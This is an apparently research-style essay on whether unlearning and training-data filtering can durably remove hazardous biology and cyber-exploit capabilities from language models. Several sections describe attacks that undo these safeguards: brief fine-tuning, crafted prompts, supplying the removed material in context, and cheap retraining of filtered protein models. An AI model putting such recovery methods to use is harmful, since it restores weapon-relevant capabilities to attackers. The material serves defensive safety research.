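Nobody can check directly whether unlearning has removed facts from a model's weights, so Deeb and Roger test it indirectly. They choose facts such that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the rest, and make the model unlearn all of them. They then teach most of the facts back and test the model on the others. If it gets those right, it can't have learned them from the retraining, so they must still have been in the weights.

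Deeb and Roger point out that this test works for facts but not for skills, because practice at one coding task helps with the next. For a skill, a better measure is how fast the model relearns it compared with a model that never had it. Google DeepMind's safety paper sets a similar standard for removal.

### How quickly the knowledge comes back

Deeb and Roger ran their test mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with 628 facts to teach back and 157 to test. They tried RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on the retain data fell by no more than 5%. Their measure was

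recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model ÷ accuracy of the original model

with both accuracies taken on the test facts after the same fine-tuning. For facts that the model had learned in pre-training, such as the dates of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88%. Guessing alone would give a rate well above zero, so the figure somewhat overstates how much survived, but most of the knowledge was clearly still there. Stronger unlearning made little difference. Even when the researchers pushed RMU so hard that accuracy on the retain data dropped to 25%, the dates came back.

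The exception was a set of invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model in an extra round of fine-tuning. After two of the three methods, the recovery rate for these was below 35%, close to chance. Facts taught in a short round of fine-tuning seem easier to erase than facts learned in pre-training. A method that looks durable on freshly taught facts may therefore fail on a byproduct skill, which a model builds up over much longer training.

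Łucki and colleagues needed even less retraining. They fine-tuned the RMU version of Zephyr-7B on ten examples that contained none of the hazardous knowledge, and its biology score rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, almost back to the original 64.4%. Those ten examples cannot have taught it the answers. The same fine-tuning brought the refusal-trained version back to 57.0%. In this test, RMU was slightly easier to undo than refusal training, even though it was supposed to remove the knowledge, which refusal training cannot do.

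The widest comparison is Che and colleagues' test of eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. They saved several versions from each method, 65 in all, and attacked each version in 11 ways. Five attacks used only prompts, and the other six tampered with the model's weights or activations. The table shows the best version from each of three methods. Representation rerouting had the best overall balance between forgetting and usefulness, and TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) is designed to withstand fine-tuning. The last column is a conversation score from 0 to 1.

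| Model | WMDP biology score | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Tampering restored more than 30 percentage points of performance on the removed skill for every method that left the model usable. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and a single step restored over 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR mostly resisted tampering, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

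The prompt attacks recovered far less of the skill than tampering did. With representation rerouting, the best prompt attack raised the model's score by two points, compared with 40 for tampering. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and lets customers send only prompts may therefore get protection from a method that would be useless in an open-weight release. Still, Łucki and colleagues raised the RMU model's score to 53.9% with a specially built prompt, although they needed access to the weights to find it.

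These results come from small models and quizzes about facts. A skill with many steps, such as building exploits, might come back more slowly because there are more steps to restore, or faster because the model keeps many of them as part of its ordinary programming ability.

### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) help explain why unlearning is so easy to reverse. They trained a small model on English and Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. They also trained an "oracle", an otherwise identical model that saw only English. A perfect unlearning method would presumably make the bilingual model behave just like the oracle, so they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs until the two behaved almost identically.

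They then fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the oracle learned it much more slowly. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, was about as slow as the oracle. All three had behaved in nearly the same way before the fine-tuning, so the difference must lie in what their weights still contained. The researchers found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract. This result is more relevant to dangerous capabilities because arithmetic is a skill.

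Distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs, suggests a practical method. A developer first suppresses the skill with ordinary unlearning, then distils the result into a fresh model. The fresh model copies the old one's behaviour but never receives the weights in which the skill is hidden. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, this made relearning the skill much slower, in some cases nearly as slow as for a model trained without the unwanted data.

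The drawback is that it means training a whole new model. Lee and colleagues' cheaper version damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation, starting from these weights:

θ_start = (1 − λ)·θ_unlearned + λ·β·N

N is random noise and β sets its size. When λ is 0 the model is undamaged, and when λ and β are both 1 it starts from scratch. More damage makes the removal last longer, but the repair takes more computing. At its strongest setting, the method was as durable as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computing that retraining would need and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

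Most of the cost of a second training run is a large expense for a company with a frontier model. For smaller models, the extra cost may be little or nothing, because companies already distil their large models into small, cheap ones and could add an unlearning step first. The claim that removal "does not last, or costs too much" is therefore weaker for a developer's smaller models than for its biggest one.

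It is less clear whether the method works for dangerous knowledge. On WMDP, with the two-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, it slowed relearning but did no better overall than some rival methods, and the MMLU score fell by 4.88%. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too briefly, using text equal to 0.015% of the original training data. Korean is also much easier to separate from English than building exploits is from programming. If the old model can still debug well, the fresh one will learn debugging from it, including the parts an attacker needs.

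### Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, October 2026) proposes a method to address entanglement. Defensive and offensive requests share vocabulary and much of their internal representation, so the method finds the directions in the model's activations that harmless requests use and allows no changes along them.

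Ronchetti feeds the model about two thousand harmless queries that closely resemble hazardous ones, and records the list of activations h for each token at the layers to be edited. For each layer, these go into one matrix:

K = average of h·hᵀ over all tokens

The main directions of K (its leading eigenvectors) are the ones that harmless queries use most. Ronchetti keeps enough of them to account for 95% of the activity and makes them the columns of a matrix V. The next matrix removes from any list of activations the part that lies along those directions:

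P = I − V·Vᵀ

The method then sends every change ΔW to the layer's weights W through P:

W′ = W + ΔW·P

If a harmless query's activations lie entirely along the protected directions, P·h is zero, so W′h equals Wh and the layer responds exactly as it did before. The edit does change the layer's response to a hazardous query that uses other directions. In the last quarter of the layers, where Ronchetti makes the edits, the protected directions take up only about 8% of the space on average. The method runs gradient ascent on cybersecurity texts in the remaining directions, with a cap that stops the error from growing without limit.

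The guarantee doesn't cover the remaining 5% of the activity or any harmless request unlike those in the sample. Ronchetti reports that the edited models still answered nearly all the harmless test queries, but this figure measures only whether a model complied, so wrong answers would count too.

Results for four small models varied widely. "Compliance" here is the share of hazardous queries that the model answered instead of refusing.

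| Model | Hazardous compliance, before → after | WMDP cybersecurity score | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |

The method worked best on Qwen, which already refused more than three-quarters of the hazardous queries, and had no effect on SmolLM3, which hardly ever refused. Ronchetti's explanation is that suppressing the technical answer makes a refusal more likely if the model already tends to refuse. WMDP scores barely changed for three of the models, which shows that they kept the knowledge. Granite lost much of its cybersecurity knowledge, but its general knowledge score also fell by 20 points. For Qwen, then, the method is closer to refusal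 training than to removing knowledge.

Ronchetti also tested whether fine-tuning would undo the change to Qwen. A version without the protective matrix regained half of its lost WMDP score within 30 steps, while the protected version had recovered nothing after 100. This is weak evidence of durability, because the protected version had lost only 1.2 percentage points, or about 24 of 1,987 questions. The main change was in compliance, which the recovery test did not measure.

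A hundred steps is also a short trial. Someone with a copy of the weights can train for thousands of steps, try many settings and start again if an attempt fails. Lee and colleagues tested attacks of up to 500 steps and found that two methods designed to resist fine-tuning became much less effective as the attacks grew longer. Ronchetti used 200 passages, adjusted only a small set of added weights, and lists longer training of all the weights as future work.

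### Rebuilding a removed skill

Ronchetti partly reversed the edit's effect on Qwen without any training. Putting one harmless question and answer before each hazardous request raised the edited model's compliance from 1.5% to 15.8%. In that case the knowledge was still in the weights. A deeper objection to unlearning is that a capable model might regain a skill even if every trace of it had been removed.

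A model can regain a removed skill by working it out from what it still knows. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) distinguishes knowledge, which often consists of particular facts, from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge across different fields. A harmful capability can come from pieces that each look harmless, so no forget set would contain it. Claude Opus 5 got far with exploits without deliberate cyber training, so erasing what such a model knows about exploits may only set it back to a point from which it can work out much of that knowledge again.

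A model can also regain a removed skill by reading the material it was made to forget. *UnUnlearning* (2024) uses its title as the name for what happens when a user puts that material into the prompt and the model acts as though it had never forgotten it. The paper concludes that even perfect unlearning would not be enough and that developers will need to filter content as well. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) also notes that users can add information through their prompts. A model that can search the web may find the material without the user's help.

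How easily a removed skill can be recovered depends on the skill. Bug-finding is mostly procedure, and the manuals are public, so a strong programming model could probably rebuild much of it. But a model can't use reasoning to recover a fact such as the year an organisation was founded. A user can paste in a virology paper, but not laboratory know-how that nobody has written down, and a novice often won't know which paper to paste.

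The usual reply is that removal can help without being perfect, as long as it costs attackers time and money. Deeb and Roger accept a version of this, writing that safety may require only that information be hard enough to access. Whether it is hard enough depends on the attacker's other options, because an attacker will take the cheapest route:

attacker's cost = min(recovering the skill, rebuilding it, getting it elsewhere)

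More durable unlearning raises only the cost of recovery, so it helps only while recovery is the cheapest of the three.

The reply is strongest when a company keeps its weights private. Li and colleagues point out that the company can apply unlearning just before it serves a model, even after a customer has fine-tuned it. An attacker then can't fine-tune the unlearned version and has to rely on prompts, which the company can monitor. Li and colleagues also suggest keeping the original model for approved users, so that security professionals and virologists still have the capabilities removed for everyone else.

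For open-weight models the reply is much weaker. Li and colleagues concede that malicious users can trivially restore the knowledge, and one person can then post the restored model for everyone else. Reversing the removal would therefore have to take more resources than even the most capable attacker has. Of the methods here, only distillation comes close to that, on small models.

A delay also helps only if people use the time to strengthen their defenses. If restoring a skill took several months, software maintainers could patch many of the flaws an attacker would want to use. But 16 training steps undid most of the methods in Che and colleagues' comparison, and that would leave maintainers no time to patch anything.

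## Preventing the skill from forming during training

Unlearning is easy to reverse because the knowledge usually stays in the weights. A developer can avoid this problem with data filtering, which means removing text related to the dangerous subject from the training data before training starts. An attacker who obtains the model then has no hidden knowledge to recover and must teach it the subject.

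### Choosing what to leave out

Training data can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so filtering has to be automated. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a two-stage filter to keep dual-use biology out of a model. The first stage searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had extracted from the 24,453 biology documents in the WMDP forget set. The list had about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's summary page for *Deep Ignorance*. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data.

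O'Brien and colleagues then scored the remaining documents with a classifier, a small language model they had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to estimate how likely a document is to be about hazardous biology. They removed documents that scored above a threshold. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing that went into training the main model.

Wherever the developer puts the threshold, the classifier makes mistakes. Precision, P, is the share of flagged documents that really are hazardous. Recall, R, is the share of hazardous documents that the classifier flags. A lower threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Researchers often combine the two in one score:

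F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A classifier with a high F1 score can still filter training data poorly. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison at Anthropic of six classifiers for finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from written instructions, scored 0.96 but was too expensive to run on the whole training set. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. The researchers combined the two in a two-step filter, but a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents used to score the classifiers.

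A filter can also work on single tokens. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up basic French from a few French phrases quoted in English documents. To remove fragments like these, a document filter must also discard a lot of the harmless text around them. Rathi and Radford instead labelled each token separately. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and biology as the related subject that the model should still learn.

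Because nobody can label billions of tokens by hand, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They chose 600 medical features in one of Google's Gemma models and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not only the last word. With these labels they trained a small classifier that reads text in both directions, because a word like "virus" can be medical or about computing.

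The experiments used the classifier in two ways. With loss masking, the model can read a medical token but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also masks the loss, but replaces the token with a blank placeholder so that the model can't read it.

### What the filtered models knew

The effect in Chen and colleagues' study was modest. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% on WMDP and the filtered one 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. The share of above-chance performance that survived was therefore

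(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.67

Chen and colleagues report a 33% reduction, with no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code. But the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject, so there was little to remove.

O'Brien and colleagues got a clearer result with models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8–9% of the total. The filtered models scored at chance when they rated each possible answer without seeing the others. This format is a better test than ordinary multiple choice, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in abilities unrelated to biology.

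Rathi and Radford filtered medical content from models' training data. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered the biology score but did not affect scores in other subjects. It also reduced biology performance less than document filtering did when the two methods removed the same amount of medical knowledge.

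A common objection is that a model needs knowledge of a danger to recognise and refuse requests about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused held-out medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. They suggest that a model only needs to detect that a question is unfamiliar. Detecting this would not help it tell acceptable questions from unacceptable ones within the filtered subject.

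### Teaching the subject back

Filtering is much harder to undo than most unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted fine-tuning on the WMDP biology documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. They found filtering more than ten times as durable as circuit breaking, the representation-rerouting method that did well in Che and colleagues' comparison. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking but did not restore any of the biology knowledge missing from the filtered models.

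Other comparisons give smaller advantages. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a 1.8-billion-parameter model needed to match the unfiltered version. It needed 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after the unlearning method RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The figures do not contradict each other, because the subjects, models and attacks all differed, but they show that filtering's protection does not always last ten times longer.

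O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands, but they expect getting good training material to be the real obstacle. The WMDP data and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and actually hazardous material would presumably be harder to assemble.

An attacker may be able to get around filtering without training the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences they tested withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little if the user could have found the same passage. A company that runs its own models could also give trusted users a filtered model connected to a restricted library, so that the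 model can use the information there.

Filtering has so far held back larger models more than smaller ones, even though larger models learn from fewer examples and might be expected to learn filtered material more easily. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared them with unfiltered models that predicted medical text equally badly. To match the largest filtered model, an unfiltered model needed about one seven-thousandth as much compute after token removal, and one-thirtieth as much after document filtering. Both gaps grew with model size.

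These are gaps between filtered and unfiltered models of the same size. A filter can become "more effective" in this sense even while the filtered model keeps improving at the dangerous skill, and misuse depends on what that model can do, not on the size of the gap. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through.

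### Protein models without viruses

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both points with specialised biology models. The study used the design of ESM-2, a family of models that treats a protein's chain of amino acids as text and learns by predicting hidden amino acids. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and a model that works well on viral proteins could help someone design a more dangerous virus.

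Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Leaving out every protein labelled as viral removed only 0.9% of the sequences. A wider filter that also caught close relatives of viral proteins removed 4.8%.

One test measures how well the model predicts which mutations leave a protein working well. The score is the rank correlation between the model's ordering of the mutations and the ordering from laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the average score on viral proteins by 0.124, while scores on other proteins hardly changed.

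The declines varied widely around the average. On six sets of measurements from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, the score fell by 0.342. Those six sets account for just over half of the total decline across all 31 viral sets. On nine sets from the influenza family, the score fell by only 0.018. The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses best, so the retrovirus score had the most room to fall.

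The filtered models still improved with size. From the smallest model to the largest, the viral score rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. Filtering prevented nearly two-thirds of the improvement, but the rest occurred even though the training data contained no proteins labelled as viral.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. The most expensive case was restoring the 3-billion-parameter model's ability to guess hidden amino acids in viral proteins. This took at most 24 exaFLOPs, or 24 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do up to 989 × 10¹² operations a second, and the researchers assume that training achieves 34% of that:

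24 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.34 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 71,400 seconds ≈ 20 hours

20 hours × $4 an hour ≈ $79

The first line is $79 rather than $80 because the time was slightly under 20 hours. The other prices use the same conversion. The ranges reflect how often the researchers checked progress.

| Model size (parameters) | Restoring the guessing of hidden amino acids | Restoring mutation prediction |
|---|---|---|
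| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs, $1–1.50 | under 0.15 exaFLOPs, under $0.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs, $14–15 | 0.6–1.2 exaFLOPs, $2–4 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs, $47–79 | 4.8–7.1 exaFLOPs, $16–23 |

Training the largest model from scratch took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, or $19,000 at the same rates, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Undoing the filter cost less than half a percent of that. The cost rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

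The cost of restoring the capability is low partly because the missing data is free. Public databases hold most known viral proteins, so an attacker does not face the $200,000 problem that O'Brien and colleagues describe. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that even O'Brien's 6.9-billion-parameter language model would cost under $100 to restore if the attacker already had suitable text. They treat the 10,000 training steps as enough to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present them as an attack that the models resisted. Either way, the computing is cheap, and the protection depends on how hard the training data is to get.

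### Confining a subject to removable parts

Filters need accurate labels, which are hard to get. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that when O'Brien's classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, its precision is only 44%, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. Missed documents are the bigger danger, because in the paper's own tests filtering lost much of its effect when it missed even a few.

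Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, tolerates such mistakes better. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which lists how much to adjust each weight. Gradient routing applies only some of these adjustments, depending on the example's label, so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in weights reserved for it. After training, the developer deletes those weights.

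Shilov and colleagues released their version, Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), in December 2025. They tested it by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removing its knowledge of Spanish. They reserved about 3% of the main components in each layer. Stories labelled as Spanish passed through the whole network but adjusted only the reserved weights. For stories labelled as English, they switched the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. Unlabelled stories adjusted all the weights as usual.

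Once the reserved weights had specialised in Spanish, new Spanish text mainly adjusted those same weights, whether or not it was labelled. Researchers call this effect absorption, and it mostly kept the unlabelled stories from spreading Spanish to the rest of the network.

SGTM is no more durable than strict filtering, however. After Shilov and colleagues used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, reteaching the subject took 92 million tokens. It took the same number after strict filtering, 85 million after looser filtering and 13 million after RMU. SGTM also slowed general learning by about 6%.

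Roland and colleagues published a related method in July 2026, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Each layer of a standard language model includes a large block of weights that processes one token at a time. GRAM keeps this block as a core and puts a smaller module beside it for each restricted domain. The layer adds up their outputs:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂·E₂(h_in) + … + m_N·E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both process it. Training on this text always updates the module, and in the main experiments it updates the rest of the network about half the time. On general text, training sometimes switches on a randomly chosen module as well, so that the core learns to work with or without one.

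The researchers measure success with a compute ratio. They train an ordinary baseline model on all the data and record how its prediction error falls. Then, for any other model,

compute ratio = baseline steps needed to reach that model's error ÷ baseline's total steps

Suppose the baseline model trains for 10,000 steps, and its error on virology papers falls to 2.4 at step 6,000 and 2.0 by the end. Another model with an error of 2.4 has a compute ratio of 0.6 (6,000 ÷ 10,000), because it predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did 60% of the way through training. The ratio should be about 1 for domains the developer wants to keep and as close to 0 as possible for those it wants to remove.

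In a small test on stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often restricted text could train the shared weights. When it never did, the model scored 0.88 on retained topics and 0.69 on removed ones. When it always did, the scores rose to 1.04 and 0.89. Training the shared weights on restricted text improved the model on the topics it was supposed to keep, but also left it with more ability on the others after their modules were removed.

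The main experiments restricted four domains: virology papers, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics documents and code in Lisp, a programming language rare enough to stand in for a company's private code. Together they made up 1% of the training data. In models with 800 million parameters, GRAM performed almost the same as separately filtered models on both the domains it kept and those it removed. Roland and colleagues then compared models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind the baseline on removed domains but stayed near it on general text, and GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size.

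When only half the data was labeled, GRAM's compute ratio on removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Even 0.60 looks high for a removed subject. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models improve on virology papers mainly by getting better at language in general, which no module can take away. Their attack was also light, using about half a million tokens per domain, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien's, and they expect a longer attack to recover more.

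GRAM is attractive because one training run can serve users with different permissions. Four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, whereas filtering would need a separately trained model for each. A developer could switch on the virology module for a vetted vaccine laboratory and the cybersecurity module for a security firm, and leave both off for everyone else. It could also delete modules before publishing the weights. Switching on all the modules at once did not make any of them work worse, although the model had never trained that way. Roland and colleagues have not tested any of this in a commercial model, and they do not know whether later fine-tuning would weaken the separation between modules.

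### Removing a topic and removing a skill

Every method so far depends on labelling text by subject. That suits virology, where a classifier can recognise the papers that contain the dangerous facts, but it suits exploit-building much less well. A developer could filter out published exploits, solutions to hacking contests and security papers. But a model also learns from manuals, forum answers and ordinary source code how to trace a crash, read C code and work out how a program lays out its memory. A developer who left those out could not train a good programming model.

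Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier looks for tokens related to medicine as a body of knowledge, while an ideal filter would remove the tokens that improve the dangerous capability. Some of those tokens might seem unrelated to medicine, so the classifier would miss them.

GRAM's cybersecurity module illustrates the difference. Its training data consists of research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems, and its score measures how well the model predicts such papers. Switching the module off makes the model worse at predicting them. Roland and colleagues did not test whether it also makes the model worse at attacking software, and models of this size would be poor at that anyway. The Lisp module has the same limitation, because the core still learns many other programming languages and a programmer who has never seen Lisp can still debug.

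O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works well for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. It has been much less reliable against toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests, which require no special facts. If they are right, exploit-building is a mixed case. A filter might remove precise facts about how to get round a particular memory protection, but models learn the patient debugging that goes with it from documents throughout the training data.

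In the protein study, training on permitted data partly restored an ability the filter was meant to prevent. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, which the filter would have allowed. Its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead, so the filter still had some effect. Training on ordinary programming could likewise restore some exploit-building skill, since the two are probably at least as closely related as non-viral and viral proteins.

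Getting training material is also less of an obstacle for attackers who want exploits. Restoring a model's virology knowledge requires collecting expert text, while its ability to build exploits can be restored through automatically checked practice, with no expert to write the answers. A filtered coding model might therefore be easier to retrain than a filtered biology model, even if the filter had worked equally well on both.

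Filtering pre-training text also does not control what a model learns later from reinforcement learning. If a model gets much of its skill from programming tasks at that stage, the developer has to choose which tasks to leave out as well. Claude Opus 5 does not show what filtering both the text and the tasks would do, since its pre-training data probably still included writing about security.

Rathi and Radford suggest choosing data by its measured influence on the capability instead of its subject, which would at least target the capability itself. For exploits, though, the most influential examples might be high-quality systems code, and the developer would again have to choose between keeping the harmful skill and losing the useful one. Roland and colleagues accept that when the two overlap heavily, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

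### An experiment on a coding model

A developer could settle much of this by training four copies of a large coding model, with the same size, computing budget and amount of data:

| Copy | Pre-training text | Reinforcement-learning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | Everything | Programming and security |
| B | Everything | Programming only |
| C | Everything except security text | Programming only |
| D | Everything except a random sample as large as C's | Programming only |

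Comparing A with B would show what practice adds, and comparing C with D would show what the security text adds. D is included because removing any large amount of text might weaken a model a little.

All four models would take the same programming tests and then try to build exploits. *ExploitGym* (2026), the benchmark of known vulnerabilities, would be a reasonable choice for the second task. The models would have to be large, because several leading models solved fewer than 15 of its tasks each, and a small model would score near zero with or without filtering. The developer would need versions without refusal training, since GPT-5.4 declined 36 times in the benchmark's tests. It would also have to count successes through flaws other than the assigned one, because capable models sometimes found an easier flaw to exploit.

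The developer would then give C security manuals and web access, and separately fine-tune it on exploit tasks until it caught up with A. Suppose C programs as well as D, seldom completes an exploit even with the manuals, and needs a large share of A's original training to catch up. Exploit-building would then be separable from programming, and the first two premises of the argument for leaving the skill in the model would fail in this case. If C builds exploits nearly as well as D, filtering security text is not worth the effort. If C catches up after a few hundred fine-tuning steps, the filter would be of little use in an open-weight release.

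Nobody seems to have published an experiment of this kind, though a developer may have run one privately. Four full training runs of a frontier model would be very expensive. A method like GRAM could reduce the cost, since a single run with a security module would produce versions with and without the material. Someone would first have to show that the method works in models far larger than 5 billion parameters, and that the separation survives reinforcement learning.

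## What removal costs in coding, reasoning and science

Even if a developer managed to permanently remove a large coding model's ability to build exploits, the developer would still need to know what else the model had lost.

Removing a dangerous capability may make a model worse at unrelated tasks. For example, a chatbot that has lost its knowledge of virology might also write worse French. The model may get worse at useful related tasks too, such as explaining to a medical student how flu vaccines work. And people lose the protective uses of the capability itself, such as checking whether a flaw in their own software would let an intruder in.

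Better methods can reduce the damage to unrelated and adjacent tasks, perhaps to almost nothing. But protective uses depend on the same skill as harmful ones, so the more completely a developer removes that skill, the more protective uses the model loses, whatever the method.

### How an average can hide the damage

Researchers usually report the damage from a removal as the change in a model's average score over many subjects, which can hide a large loss in one of them. For example, if a model scores 80% in each of 50 subjects, and a removal lowers its microbiology score to 30% without changing the others, its average drops only to 79%.

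What a particular user loses depends on what that user does with the model:

loss to a user = Σ wᵢ · (beforeᵢ − afterᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the share of the user's work in subject i. The exam gives every subject a weight of 1/50, so the loss is one point. For a hospital laboratory with half its questions in microbiology, the loss is at least 25 points.

A single figure can also mislead about the skill the developer wanted to remove. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) points out that knowledge of cyberattacks consists of many separate concepts, such as how to evade defences, and that one accuracy score can't show which of them unlearning erased.

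### What RMU did to neighbouring subjects

RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, seemed to do little damage to general ability because the average score on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, hardly changed. The table shows Yi-34B's results by subject under the first version of the method, which Li and colleagues called CUT before they revised and renamed it.

| Subject | Before | After |
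|---|---|---|
| All 57 subjects | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| College biology | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| College computer science | 67.0% | 52.0% |
| Virology | 56.6% | 27.7% |
| Computer security | 84.0% | 46.0% |

On ordinary exam questions, accuracy in virology fell nearly to the 25% expected from guessing, and accuracy in computer security fell by 38 points. If all the subjects counted equally, these two drops would lower the average by only 1.2 points. The revised method had the same fault. Li and colleagues write that it preserved general biology and computer science knowledge in Zephyr-7B but removed introductory virology and computer security.

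Part of the damage came from the choice of retain set. Li and colleagues had collected text on neighbouring subjects, such as general biology, databases and operating systems, to protect the model's knowledge of them. They used Wikipedia articles instead, because removal worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set. When the two were similar, the model could relearn the material being removed.

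The same team also tried the revised method on harmless subjects, which gives some idea of how much the damage depends on the neighbour.

| Removed subject | Its score | Neighbour | Neighbour's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8% → 27.0% | Mathematics | 34.6% → 29.2% |
| Law | 56.7% → 27.8% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% → 37.0% |
| Economics | 60.2% → 27.3% | Econometrics | 45.6% → 41.2% |

Jurisprudence lost about three-quarters of its score above guessing, while econometrics lost about a fifth. This is likely because jurisprudence uses the same vocabulary and cases as law, whereas econometrics is largely statistics.

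The test of dangerous knowledge itself contains some useful knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a check of 128 cybersecurity questions from WMDP, in which people judged 20 to be harmless. One asks which command changes a file's permissions. The model in that study, Gemma 2 9B, scored 58% before unlearning. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and could only guess at the rest, it would score

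(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) ÷ 128 ≈ 30%

After unlearning, a model that could still answer all 20 harmless questions would score about 37%. A model that scores 25%, which unlearning papers often treat as the ideal result, has probably forgotten some everyday computing as well. The first version of RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score to 24.9%.

### Newer methods and narrower targets

More recent methods do less damage, at least on exams. *AGT^AO* (2026) reports that after its method removed WMDP's cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, the model scored 51% in college computer science, compared with 50% before. After plain gradient ascent, it scored 15%, well below guessing, and its answers were jumbled words. The comparison is encouraging, but computer security is the subject closest to the removed knowledge, and that was where RMU did the most harm.

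Removal does the least damage to a model's other abilities when the target is a small set of isolated facts. Models trained on code sometimes memorise passwords and personal details from it, which they don't need for programming tasks. *Scrub It Out!* (2025) erased such details from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and kept 99.99% of its performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

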